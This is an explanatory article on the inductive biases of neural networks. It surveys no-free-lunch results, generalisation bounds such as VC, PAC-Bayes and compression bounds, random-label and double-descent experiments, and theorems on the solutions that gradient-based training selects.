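# Inductive biases of neural networks: what the evidence shows and the search for a unifying mathematical theory

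## What an inductive bias is and why every learner needs one

In machine learning, an inductive bias is anything other than the training data that makes a learning method prefer one function to another when both fit the data. The usual definition comes from the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 described bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training examples (quoted in *AI Biases as Asymmetries*, a 2025 review of what researchers mean by "bias"). In this sense, the word does not imply prejudice or a mistake.

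Neural networks are the learning method behind most current AI systems, and nobody designed most of their inductive biases. Engineers choose a network's layout and training procedure. Researchers have had to discover, by proof and experiment, which function the network then learns out of the many that fit the training data. They have no single mathematical theory that covers their findings.

### Networks, training and error

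A neural network computes a function using many small units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable factors, called weights or parameters, adds up the results and applies a fixed nonlinear function to the sum. The layout of units and connections is the network's architecture. Given an architecture, the values of the weights determine which function the network computes from inputs to outputs. For a network that classifies images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour images in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks, the input is an image's pixel values and the output is a class.

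Training usually starts from random weights. A loss function measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct labels on the training examples, and calculus gives the direction of change in the weights that reduces the loss fastest. Gradient descent moves all the weights a small step in that direction, then recalculates the direction and repeats. In practice, engineers mostly use stochastic gradient descent, which estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) note in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* that large networks trained this way routinely get every training label right. Researchers call such an exact fit, including any noise in the data, interpolation.

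Training error is the share of training examples that the network gets wrong. The error that matters in practice is the expected error on new examples from the same source. Nobody can compute this directly, so researchers estimate it by the test error, the share of mistakes on labelled examples held out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between training error and expected error. *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) illustrates the set-up with a shopper who buys and tastes a few mangoes, then wants to predict from colour and softness whether another mango is good.

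"The same source" means that training examples and new examples are all independent draws from one fixed probability distribution. This is called the i.i.d. assumption, for "independent and identically distributed". For the shopper, tomorrow's mangoes must come from the same mix as last week's. If the stall changes supplier, the assumption fails, and a low test error on the old fruit guarantees nothing about the error on the new fruit.

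### Why the data do not settle the function

Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026), in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*, give an example in which the possible functions can be counted. A function's inputs and outputs are whole numbers from 0 to 18, and three of its values are known: f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11. The task is to predict f(0).

Most people would guess 0, because f(x) = x fits. So does the cubic

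f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11),

with arithmetic modulo 19, which means keeping only the remainder after division by 19. The product is zero at 4, 8 and 11, so the cubic matches all three observations. At zero the product equals −352, which is 9 modulo 19, and the cubic therefore predicts f(0) = 9. There are many more candidates. Sixteen inputs remain unobserved and each could have any of 19 values, so 19¹⁶ functions fit the data, about 288 quintillion. Exactly 19¹⁵ of them give f(0) = 0, exactly as many give f(0) = 9, and the same holds for every other value.

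In general, with n possible inputs, k possible outputs and m observations, kⁿ⁻ᵐ functions fit the observations. At any unobserved input, for each possible output, kⁿ⁻ᵐ⁻¹ of these functions give that output. This is a simple no-free-lunch theorem. Any procedure that predicts f(0) from the three observations is right for one in 19 of the functions that fit them.

Wolpert (1996), in *The Lack of a Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*, gave the best-known version of the no-free-lunch result, which concerns error on inputs outside the training set. Wolpert argues that any two learning algorithms perform equally well on average over all possible targets. This includes cross-validation, the standard practice of choosing the method that does best on held-out data, and "anti-cross-validation", which chooses the method that does worst. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The No-Free-Lunch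 Theorems of Supervised Learning*, illustrate the effect with someone who predicts on each of three mornings whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it was on earlier days. There are eight possible histories. Every prediction rule makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in three and three mistakes in one, whether the rule expects more of the same or the opposite.

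Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept the arithmetic but reject the conclusion that all algorithms are equivalent. The averaging gives every possible world the same weight, which amounts to assuming that past examples carry no information about unseen ones, and so that learning is impossible. Wolpert had argued that the users of an algorithm must show that it suits the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that he must justify equal weights, and indeed the use of any probability distribution over possible worlds. They keep a weaker claim, which needs no averaging, that every procedure that maps data alone to conclusions does badly in some situation where another procedure does well. This claim is enough to show that every learner needs a bias, and it allows some biases to suit the actual world better than others.

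Experience can sharpen a learner's existing bias towards some functions, but it cannot produce the first one. Ebtekar and colleagues apply the same count one level up, treating each past problem as an observation and the next problem as an unobserved input. All possible next problems remain equally represented among the sequences that fit the past. They add a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes one fixed function and survives a day only if it returns the right value for that day's input. After three days, with inputs 4, 8 and 11, every survivor agrees with the three observations. But if the original population contained all functions equally, the survival rate on day four is no better than chance.

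### Prior and posterior

Bayesian statistics expresses a bias as a set of weights on functions. The prior is the weight of each function before any data arrive, and the posterior is its weight afterwards. For a function f and training data S, Bayes' rule gives

P(f | S) = P(S | f) P(f) / P(S).

Here P(f) is the prior, P(f | S) is the posterior and P(S | f) is the probability of the data if f is the true function. If the labels have no noise, P(S | f) is 1 when f fits all the observed labels and 0 otherwise. Dividing by P(S) only rescales the weights so that they sum to one.

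Suppose the prior on the 0-to-18 problem gives equal weight to all 19¹⁹ functions. The three observations eliminate all but 19¹⁶ of them, and those that remain still have equal weights, so the probability that f(0) = 0 is 1/19 both before and after the observations. Now suppose the prior gives f(x) = x a thousand times the weight of the cubic. Both functions fit the observations, so the ratio is still a thousand to one afterward, because the prior alone determines the relative weights of the functions that fit.

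Mingard and colleagues tested the equal-weights learner on a small task. The target functions had seven yes-or-no inputs, giving 128 possible input combinations, and the researchers used 64 for training and 64 for testing. The learner picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ functions with no training error, and it did no better than chance on the test half.

### Restriction and preference

An inductive bias can exclude functions (a restriction bias) or rank them (a preference bias). On the 0-to-18 problem, a learner restricted to straight lines has 361 functions to choose from, and only f(x) = x passes through the three points. A learner that considers all polynomials up to the cubic has 130,321 functions to choose from, and 19 of them fit, one for each possible value of f(0). If this learner has a preference bias and always chooses the fitting polynomial of lowest degree, it also arrives at f(x)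 = x.

The small size of a class of functions is not enough reason to prefer it. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that there are also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, including the cubic that predicts 9. Nothing in the data favours the lines over these cubics. Low degree is not a dependable guide either, because it fails badly for the function that returns 0 below ten and 10 from ten upwards, which most people would also call simple. *Solomonoff induction* (2026), a critical study of a theory of universal prediction, concludes that any predictor implements a simplicity bias under some measure of simplicity. A claim that networks prefer simple functions is therefore meaningful only if it specifies the measure.

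Convolutional networks, a family of image networks, are the usual example of restriction. They apply the same small set of weights at every position in the image, so shifting an object shifts the response correspondingly. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Wilson (2025) argues that such hard limits are unnecessary and often harmful. He recommends a very flexible class of functions with a "soft" preference for some of them over others. His main example is a high-order polynomial with a penalty that grows with the order of each term. Given points on a straight line, it returns the line, and it uses higher-order terms only when fitting the data requires them. In his tests, a penalised 15th-order polynomial did at least as well as unpenalised 2nd-order and 15th-order polynomials at every training set size. He also cites work on molecules in which a network with a soft preference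 for rotational symmetry matched one with the symmetry built in.

The boundary between the two kinds of bias is not sharp. A prior weight of zero is a restriction, and a weight of one in a quintillion has almost the same effect. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026), a reply to critics in a debate about language models and linguistics, argues that soft constraints matter more than hard limits in large networks. Two of those critics, Rawski and Heinz, doubt that the distinction makes sense. At least for networks that can fit almost any labelling of their training data, the hard limits do little to determine which function the network learns.

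Wilson's penalty is part of the training objective, where it can trade some accuracy on the training data for a simpler function. Sterkenburg and colleagues use the word "regularisation" only for that trade, not for the choice among functions that all fit the training data perfectly. In much of deep learning, the preference for some functions over others comes instead from the architecture, the initialisation or the optimiser, and researchers call this implicit bias.

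### Where a network's bias comes from

The architecture determines which functions the weights can express and how many settings of the weights yield each one. The initialisation, the distribution of the random starting weights, also matters. In networks with tanh units, Mingard and colleagues found that a wider spread of starting weights weakened the bias towards functions with compressible output tables and raised the test error on simple targets. With ReLU units, which pass on positive sums and replace negative ones with zero, the spread made little difference to that bias.

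The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the weights, chooses among the settings that fit. Researchers disagree about how much it contributes. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, cite experiments in which plain gradient descent and the stochastic version differed by at most a few per cent in generalisation, and conclude that the stochastic version is not the fundamental source of good generalisation. The order of the examples can also have an effect, since each step starts where the previous one ended. Earlier training also contributes to the bias. A network that has already processed a large body of text brings information to a new task that the new training set does not contain. Ebtekar and colleagues model its weights as an oracle, a store of background information for which they prove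 an optimality theorem. The text is data for the original training but part of the bias for everything after it, so what counts as bias depends on which data one calls the training data.

Training adjusts a network's weights, but how well the network generalises depends on the function it computes. Valle Pérez and colleagues call the link between the two the parameter–function map, which assigns to each setting of the weights θ the function f_θ that the network computes. The map is many-to-one. For example, swapping two units in the same layer, together with all their connections, changes the weights but not the function. Some functions correspond to far larger regions of weight space than others. Drawing the weights at random from the initial distribution gives each function a probability, and these probabilities form a Bayesian prior over functions. According to *Neural networks are a priori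 biased towards Boolean functions with low entropy* (2019), this prior is informative about trained networks as long as stochastic gradient descent approximates Bayesian inference well enough.

### Error size and generalisation strategy

Researchers use "generalisation" to mean two easily confused things. One is the size of the error on new data from the same source. The other is a trained network's generalisation strategy, which is the rule it follows on inputs where several rules that fit the training data give different answers.

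The line and the cubic show how far these can diverge. They agree only at 4, 8 and 11. If all 19 inputs are equally likely and the line is the true function, the cubic is wrong on 16 of them (84 per cent), and any reasonable test set will reveal the error. But if the source only produces the inputs 4, 8 and 11, both functions have zero training error, zero test error and no generalisation gap, even though they disagree about f(0).

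Image classifiers raise the same problem. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline appears with fur, and an elephant's outline appears with wrinkled grey skin. A network could therefore classify by shape or by texture, and both rules might score equally well on held-out photographs from the same collection. But given an image with a cat's outline and an elephant's skin, a shape rule returns "cat" and a texture rule returns "elephant". Experiments with such images found that many standard networks classify by texture, which their scores on ordinary photographs had given no reason to expect. Expected error is an average over the source distribution, so an image that the source almost never produces contributes almost nothing to it, even if classifying that image correctly matters a great deal to someone.

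## What generalisation bounds guarantee for neural networks

Statistical learning theory studies how large a model's error on new data can be. Its central results are generalisation bounds, theorems that cap the generalisation gap or the expected error with a stated probability. Researchers can compute a bound from the training set and the trained network, but it is hard to make the cap low enough to be useful. A bound is vacuous if it adds nothing to what was already known, for example if it caps an error rate at 100 per cent or more.

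### Uniform convergence and capacity

If a function is chosen before anyone looks at the data, its training error is a good estimate of its expected error, because the average over many independent draws is usually close to the expected value. This reasoning does not apply to a trained network, because training selects the network for doing well on the same data. Similarly, if someone tosses 1,000 fair coins ten times each, the best coin will almost certainly show at least nine heads, but that record does not help predict its next ten tosses.

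The classical remedy is to require that training error be close to expected error for every function in the class at once, so that it doesn't matter how the learner chose its function. Sterkenburg and colleagues call a sample ε-representative if the two errors differ by at most ε for every function in the class. A class has the uniform convergence property if, for any ε and δ, there is a sample size at which the sample is ε-representative with probability at least 1 − δ, whatever distribution the data come from.

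Whether a class has the uniform convergence property depends on its capacity, or flexibility in fitting arbitrary labels. For yes-or-no labels, the standard measure of capacity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, which is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible labelling. Straight lines in the plane can split the three points of a triangle in all eight ways but cannot split any four points in all sixteen, so their VC dimension is 3. Vapnik and Chervonenkis proved in 1971 that a class has the uniform convergence property exactly when its VC dimension is finite, and a lower VC dimension gives a tighter bound. Capacity does not depend only on the number of parameters, since the sine curves sin(αx) have one parameter, α, and infinite VC dimension.

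*Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) states that, for ReLU networks of depth d and width h trained on n examples, this approach gives a bound on the gap that grows like dh/√n. For a network with five layers of 1,024 units, trained on the 60,000 images of handwritten digits in the MNIST training set, the formula gives about 21 if constants are ignored. A bound above 1 is vacuous, and the formula would reach 1 only with about 26 million training images.

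### A bound that weights each function

Another way to allow for selection works even for an infinite class, provided that one can list its members. Give every function h a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with all the weights summing to at most one. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

expected error(h) ≤ training error(h) + √[ (ln 1/P(h) + ln 1/δ) / 2n ].

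Wilson calls this the countable hypothesis bound. The proof starts from Hoeffding's inequality, which implies that a fixed function's training error understates its expected error by more than t with probability at most e^(−2nt²). Setting e^(−2nt²) equal to δP(h) and solving for t gives the square root. The probability that the bound fails for at least one function is then at most the sum of δP(h) over all functions, which is at most δ.

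Description lengths provide convenient weights. If a function has a b-bit description in a code where no description is the beginning of another, it can have weight 2^(−b), and ln 1/P(h) is about 0.693b. Take n = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, and δ = 0.05. A 5,000-bit description adds √(3,469/100,000), or about 0.19, to the bound. If a network with such a description makes no training errors, then with 95 per cent confidence it misclassifies at most 19 per cent of new images. A million-bit description adds about 2.6, which makes the bound vacuous. The confidence level hardly matters, since reducing δ to one in a million raises the 5,000-bit figure only from 0.1862 to 0.1865.

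An error bound for CIFAR-10 is useful only if it is below 90 per cent, the error rate of random guessing among ten classes. This requires a description of the network shorter than about 117,000 bits, or 15 kilobytes. A network with 1.65 million weights stored at 32 bits each takes up 53 million bits, so it must be compressed to less than about 1/450 of that size for the bound to be useful.

The bound remains valid if the prior is badly chosen, but it becomes loose. Wilson stresses that the prior need not include the true function and that the learner need not use the prior. A researcher can train a network by any method, record its training error, compress the network to a file using a code fixed beforehand, and put the file's length into the formula.

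### From one function to many: PAC-Bayes

PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester developed in the late 1990s, extend the same idea to a distribution over functions. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) Once the data are in, the researcher chooses a distribution Q, and the bound covers the average error of functions drawn from Q. A common version is

average expected error ≤ average training error + √[ (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n ].

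The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how much Q differs from the prior P. It is the average of ln(Q/P) over functions drawn from Q. If Q contains only one function h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), as before. If Q is spread evenly over 1,024 functions with the same prior weight as h, the divergence is lower than this by ln 1,024, or ten bits.

The saving can be much larger for a network's weights. A solution is flat if small changes to the weights barely affect the training loss. Q can then cover a wide region around the solution, which removes the need to specify each weight precisely. Despite the name, Q need not be the posterior that Bayes' rule would give.

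### Networks that fit random labels

By 2016 networks were far too large for capacity bounds based on their size to be informative. A capacity argument might still have worked if training reached only a small, simple subset of the functions a network can represent. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested this in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* by replacing the training labels with random ones and leaving the training settings unchanged.

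A small version of the Inception image network, with 1.65 million weights, fitted every training label on CIFAR-10 when the labels were random, but got only 9.78 per cent of the test images right, which is about chance. With true labels and the same settings, it also fitted every training label and got 85.75 per cent of the test images right. A larger Inception network reached 95.20 per cent training accuracy on about a million randomly labelled ImageNet images in 1,000 categories. Training on random labels took only a small constant factor longer than training on true labels. The CIFAR-10 networks also fitted images made of random pixels.

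A uniform convergence bound has to hold for every distribution, including one with random labels. With random labels, the gap between training and test accuracy is about 90 percentage points, so no such bound for the functions that this training can reach could be much below 0.9, even when the labels are real. Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a class of functions can fit random binary labels on the training inputs, is near its maximum because the networks can fit random labels. Zhang and colleagues also rejected uniform stability, which measures how much replacing one training example can change the result. It does not depend on the labels, so it cannot distinguish the network with 85.75 per cent test accuracy from the one with 9.78 per cent.

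Explicit regularisation did not fully explain why the networks generalised. With weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and random cropping of the images, the small Inception network reached 89.05 per cent test accuracy, only about three points more than without them. Most of the networks could still fit random labels with weight decay on, but AlexNet could not.

### Benign interpolation and double descent

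Suppose label noise makes even the best possible classifier wrong on a share q of new examples. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that a network with zero training error then has a generalisation gap of at least q, however much data it was trained on. A bound on the gap that shrinks to zero with more data cannot apply to such a network. Yet such networks often predict well, which Sterkenburg and colleagues call benign interpolation. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted every wrong label, and their test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels instead of jumping to chance.

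Textbooks predict that error on new data follows a U-shaped curve as a class of functions grows. The error first falls, because the class can capture more of the real pattern, and then rises as the learner starts to fit noise. Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, found that the error can fall again as the class keeps growing, a pattern they named double descent.

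Their clearest experiment used 10,000 MNIST digits and a two-layer network whose first layer was fixed at random values, so training adjusted only the N output coefficients. When several settings fitted the data exactly, they used the one with the smallest norm (the square root of the sum of squared coefficients). As N grew, test error fell and then rose to a peak at N = 10,000, where an exact fit first became possible and the classifier was useless. As N increased further, the error dropped below its earlier minimum. An ordinary network with one hidden layer, trained on 4,000 digits, gave a similar curve that peaked near 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units.

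Belkin and colleagues attribute the second descent to an inductive bias towards smooth functions. At the peak, the few functions that fit the data must bend sharply to pass through every point. A larger class contains more functions that fit exactly, including some with smaller norms, which tend to be smoother. In a one-dimensional example with ten data points, increasing the number of random features from 40 to 4,000 reduced the norm from about 695 to about 159 and visibly smoothed the curve. This explanation holds only if smooth functions suit the data, as they seem to for digits.

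Double descent also has limits. Belkin and colleagues estimated that interpolating ImageNet could take around a billion weights, more than many networks of the time had, so they considered the old U-shaped curve the better guide there. They also found double descent in random forests, which average many decision trees. Curth and colleagues (2023) argued that for several non-neural methods the curve becomes U-shaped again if one measures capacity by the effective number of parameters, but they did not examine deep networks.

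### Where uniform convergence fails

After the random-label experiments, many researchers replaced the parameter count in their bounds with norms of the trained weights, hoping to capture which networks training selects. To test how such bounds change with n, the number of training examples, Nagarajan and Kolter trained five-layer networks on MNIST. They updated the weights after each example and stopped when the network classified 99 per cent of the training digits correctly by a fixed margin. Test error fell as n^(−0.43), while two leading bounds rose at least as fast as n^0.68. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut test error by more than 60 per cent but increase the bounds by a factor of about 4.8 or more. The problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch.

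Nagarajan and Kolter then proved that in some settings no uniform convergence bound can give a useful guarantee, even if it covers only the functions that training produces. Their simplest example is a linear classifier. Each input has a few signal coordinates that determine its label and far more noise coordinates, which outnumber the training examples. Gradient descent learns correct weights for the signal coordinates. Its weights for the noise coordinates are the sum of the training examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its label (+1 or −1). Random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the noise weights contribute almost nothing on a new input and the expected error is tiny.

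Reversing the sign of every noise coordinate in the training set produces a set that was just as likely to arise, yet the classifier gets every example in it wrong. A uniform convergence bound can ignore a small fraction of possible samples, but it must ignore the same samples for all the classifiers. Each classifier has its own bad sample, and no small fraction of the possible samples includes all the bad ones. The best possible uniform convergence bound is therefore at least 1 − ε, even though the expected error is at most ε.

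Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a ReLU network with 100,000 hidden units, trained to tell apart points on two concentric spheres of radius 1 and 1.1 in 1,000 dimensions. When they moved each training point to the other sphere and switched its label, the network misclassified every point, even though its error on fresh test points kept falling with more data. They conjecture that deep networks generally learn functions that are simple on a large scale, with tiny fluctuations around the training points. Their proof covers only particular settings, and uniform convergence might still work for networks trained with weight decay.

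### Ranking networks by complexity

A bound that is too large to be a useful guarantee might still rank networks correctly, with lower values for those that generalise better. To test this, Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues trained more than 10,000 convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 and a set of house-number photographs (*Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, 2019). They varied seven settings, including depth, width, batch size, learning rate and optimiser, and compared 40 complexity measures with the observed generalisation gaps.

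Their score was Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and −1 if they disagree on every pair. A high value can mislead, because a measure that ranked networks by depth alone, with ties broken at random, would score 0.362. Jiang and colleagues therefore also compared networks that differed in only one setting and averaged the results over all seven settings, which lowered the depth measure's score to 0.11.

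Many measures based on norms did badly. One of the best-known, the product of the layers' spectral norms (the most that each layer can stretch an input), had a strong negative correlation with generalisation. Measures of sharpness (the opposite of flatness), including those taken from PAC-Bayes bounds, did best overall.

However, the averages hid serious failures. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 of these measures over 1.6 million comparisons. Each measure predicted the wrong direction of change every time in at least one experimental setting. On the house-number data alone, several measures were fairly reliable in 90 per cent of the settings. *Position* (2025) still describes many generalisation measures as fragile.

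Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues showed in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) that part of the problem is unavoidable. They call a bound uniformly tight if it is close to the true error for every learning algorithm and every distribution. The line and the cubic on the numbers 0 to 18 illustrate why a bound computed only from the training data and the learned function cannot achieve this. Suppose a learner sees the three known points and returns the line. If all inputs are equally likely, its expected error is zero when the line is the true function and 84 per cent when the cubic is. An estimate based only on the line and the three points must be the same in both cases, so it is off by at least 42 percentage points in one of them.

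Their theorem makes this general. If the training set is no larger than half the VC dimension, every estimator of this kind is off by about one eighth or more for at least 49 per cent of the combinations of algorithm and distribution. Letting the bound depend on the algorithm only partly helps. If an algorithm learns enough of the parity functions, which indicate whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones, no estimator for it can be accurate to within one quarter on all distributions. Gastpar and colleagues conclude that a tight bound needs assumptions about the algorithm or the data, though they accept that their theorems can be read in other ways.

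### Bounds that are not vacuous

Some bounds are non-vacuous even for large networks. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) obtained such bounds for networks with millions of weights trained on only tens of thousands of examples. The method searches directly for a distribution Q over the weights that minimises the PAC-Bayes bound. The guarantee applies to a stochastic network, whose weights are drawn afresh from Q for each prediction. Wilson reports that the method also distinguished real labels from random ones, giving non-vacuous bounds for structured MNIST data and vacuous bounds for noisy data.

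Compression has since produced tighter bounds. Wilson cites a 2022 bound by Lotfi and colleagues that caps the error of a CIFAR-10 network with millions of weights at 16.6 per cent, with at least 95 per cent confidence. To get that figure from the countable bound above, even a network with no training errors would need a description of at most about 4,000 bits, or 500 bytes.

Language models raise further difficulties, because neighbouring pieces of text are not independent and the usual loss has no upper limit. Wilson reports that Lotfi, Finzi and their colleagues adapted the bounds to handle both problems and obtained non-vacuous guarantees for models with billions of weights. Some of these bounds become tighter as the models grow. A 2025 paper by Finzi, Wilson and colleagues relates these bounds to the "Chinchilla" scaling laws, which describe how loss falls as models and training data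 grow together.

Wilson concludes that deep learning does not require rethinking generalisation. He argues that a flexible hypothesis class with a soft inductive bias towards compressible functions explains both the fitting of random labels and double descent. He reproduces benign interpolation with a 150th-order version of his penalised polynomial, which fits pure noise exactly but also fits a reasonable curve to structured data. Double descent occurs, he argues, because flat solutions occupy more of the weight space as networks grow beyond the interpolation threshold, which makes them easier to find. These solutions are also more compressible, so the bound can fall even as the parameter count rises.

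This is a good answer to the claim that no existing theorem can handle enormous networks, but a weaker explanation of why a particular trained network works. Nagarajan and Kolter observe that the strongest bounds often apply to a compressed, randomised or otherwise altered version of the network. In their linear example, deleting the noise part of the weights gives a classifier with an excellent bound, but no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier. Wilson replies, correctly, that the countable and PAC-Bayes bounds also cover networks with fixed weights. But if compression changes the function, the guarantee applies to the compressed network, not the original.

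### What a tight bound leaves open

The prior is an assumption in these bounds. The countable bound holds for any prior chosen in advance, but it is tight only if the functions that fit the data have substantial weight under that prior. Ebtekar and colleagues explain that a small class prevents overfitting but may contain no good function, while a universal class with soft preferences contains one but guards against overfitting only if the preferences suit the problem. Sterkenburg and colleagues add that compression bounds succeed on real images because of an assumption about the structure of those images, which the bounds do not supply. The bounds also do not explain why training found a compressible network, because researchers establish that it is compressible by compressing it after training.

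Even a tight bound does not determine which function a network has learned. Suppose that two image classifiers, one relying on shape and the other on texture, both fit all 50,000 training images and each have a 5,000-bit description. The formula gives both the same guarantee of at most 19 per cent error. If both satisfied the 16.6 per cent bound, they could still disagree on up to 33.2 per cent of new images from the same source. They could disagree on every image that the source never produces without violating either bound.

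### Four tests for a rival formalism

Generalisation bounds set a standard for any mathematical theory of inductive bias that might replace or extend them. Such a theory should rest on one defined quantity that researchers can measure on real networks and that remains valid across architectures and optimisers. A theorem should tie this quantity to an outcome that matters.

VC dimension has a single definition, and the generalisation bound based on it holds for any architecture or optimiser. Researchers can calculate an upper limit on VC dimension from a network's size, but for large networks the resulting generalisation bounds are vacuous. Norms and sharpness are easy to measure, but their relation to the generalisation gap changes from one experimental setting to another.

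Compression and PAC-Bayes bounds come closest to meeting the standard. They use description length or, more generally, divergence from a prior. This quantity is exactly defined once the prior is fixed, though different researchers can choose different priors. Researchers can measure it on networks with billions of weights, at least after compressing or randomising them. The bounds hold for any architecture and optimiser, but they are not guaranteed to be tight for all of them. They limit the expected error on data from the same source as the training data, but do not cover which generalisation strategy a network uses.

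## Theorems about the solutions that training selects

For some simple models, researchers can prove which function training will return. A typical theorem shows that, among all the solutions that fit the data, a training method finds the one that minimises some quantity that the objective does not include. A generalisation bound, by contrast, applies to whichever function training returns but does not predict which one it will be.

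### One equation with three answers

Suppose a model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example is the input (1, 2) with the label 5. The model fits the example whenever

w₁ + 2w₂ = 5.

Every point on this line is a perfect fit. Three training methods that start from (0, 0) and take small steps end at three different points.

| Method | Solution (w₁, w₂) | What the solution minimises | Prediction at (1, 0) |
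|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | (1, 2) | Euclidean norm (ℓ2) | 1 |
| Sign descent | (5/3, 5/3) | size of the largest weight (ℓ∞) | 5/3 |
| Greedy coordinate descent | (0, 2.5) | sum of the sizes of the weights (ℓ1) | 0 |

With squared error, the gradient is always a multiple of the input (1, 2), so gradient descent moves along the points (t, 2t) until t = 1. Sign descent uses only the sign of each gradient component, so both weights grow equally. Greedy coordinate descent changes only the weight with the largest gradient, which here is always w₂. The prediction at the input (1, 0) is w₁, which the training example does not determine, so the predictions differ only because of the training method.

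The gradient-descent result holds for any linear model with more weights than examples. Each gradient is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so weights that start at zero always remain such a sum. Suppose they converge to a solution w*, and let w* + v be any other solution. Both give the same predictions on the training inputs, so v is perpendicular to every training input and therefore to w*. By Pythagoras,

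‖w* + v‖² = ‖w*‖² + ‖v‖²,

which makes w* the shortest solution. In the example, the other solutions are (1, 2) + s(2, −1), and their squared length is 5 + 5s².

In *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry*, Gunasekar, Lee and colleagues (2018) show that the result does not depend on the step size or on whether training uses random batches, as long as the weights converge to a solution. Adding momentum, which carries over part of the previous step, does not change the result either, provided the weights start at zero. From any other starting point, plain gradient descent finds the solution nearest to that point.

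All three methods in the table are forms of steepest descent, which takes the step that reduces the loss fastest relative to the step's length in some norm. With one training example, steepest descent finds the solution that is smallest in that norm, because the direction of the step never changes. With several examples, the gradient is a changing mixture of the inputs, and for most norms the steps no longer add up to a minimum-norm solution. Gunasekar and colleagues show this with three weights and two examples, (1, 1, 1) with label 1 and (1, 2, 0) with label 10. Under the ℓ4/3 norm, which lies between ℓ1 and ℓ2, the final weights depended on the step size, and even infinitely small steps missed the minimum-norm solution.

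### Maximum margin

Classifiers usually train on a loss that never quite reaches zero. The logistic loss on a correctly classified example with score z is log(1 + e^(−z)), which keeps falling as z grows. If a linear classifier can separate the two classes, training therefore makes the weights grow without limit. The direction of the weights determines every classification, so theorems describe the direction they approach.

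The margin of a linear classifier is the lowest score of any training example divided by the norm of the weights. For the Euclidean norm, this is the distance from the decision boundary to the nearest example. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, for almost all separable data sets, gradient descent from any starting weights approaches the direction with the largest Euclidean margin.

This happens because an example with a large score z contributes about e^(−z) to the gradient. If two examples have scores of 10 and 12, the nearer one contributes about 7 times as much. Once the weights double, the scores are 20 and 24, and the ratio is about 55. In the end only the nearest examples affect the direction, and the weights become a weighted sum of those examples, as the maximum-margin solution requires. Convergence is very slow because the norm of the weights grows only with the logarithm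 of the number of steps. Going from a thousand steps to a million roughly doubles it.

For this kind of loss, Gunasekar and colleagues prove that steepest descent with small enough steps does approach the largest possible margin in the norm that defines it. With a single positive example at (1, 2), the three methods in the table approach the directions (1, 2), (1, 1) and (0, 1), the same as before.

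Lyu and Li extended the Euclidean result to many deep networks in work first released in 2019. It covers homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all the weights by z multiplies the output by z^L for some fixed L. A ReLU network of depth L without bias terms (constants added to each unit's sum) is an example. The theorem applies once training has fitted the data well enough. As Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, summarise it, any direction that the weights approach satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for the problem

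minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to yᵢ f(xᵢ; θ) ≥ 1 for every training example.

Here θ stands for all the weights and yᵢ is +1 or −1. The KKT conditions test for local stationarity. A linear classifier that meets them has the largest margin, but a deep network may have many stationary points, some with much smaller margins than others. The theorem does not determine which one training reaches.

### Products of weights and low rank

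Changing a model's parametrisation can change its bias even if the set of functions stays the same. Suppose the weights in w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 are squares, w₁ = u₁² and w₂ = u₂², and gradient descent adjusts u₁ and u₂ in tiny steps. Each w then grows at a rate proportional to its own size times its coefficient in the equation. If both start at ε, then w₁ = εe^τ and w₂ = εe^(2τ) for the same τ, so w₁ = √(εw₂). With ε = 10⁻⁶ the solution is about (0.002, 2.499), almost the same as the one from greedy coordinate descent. With ε = 1 it is about (1.35, 1.82). The prediction at (1, 0) therefore depends on both the parametrisation and the size of the starting weights.

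The same effect favours low rank in matrices. A matrix stretches space along perpendicular directions by factors called its singular values, and its rank is the number of these that are not zero. When training adjusts U and V in a product W = UVᵀ, as in a two-layer linear network, W grows faster in directions where it is already large. Gunasekar and colleagues conjectured in 2017 that gradient descent on such a product, with tiny steps from nearly zero, finds the matrix with the smallest nuclear norm (the sum of the singular values) among those that fit the measurements. Li and colleagues later proved this under an additional condition on the measurements.

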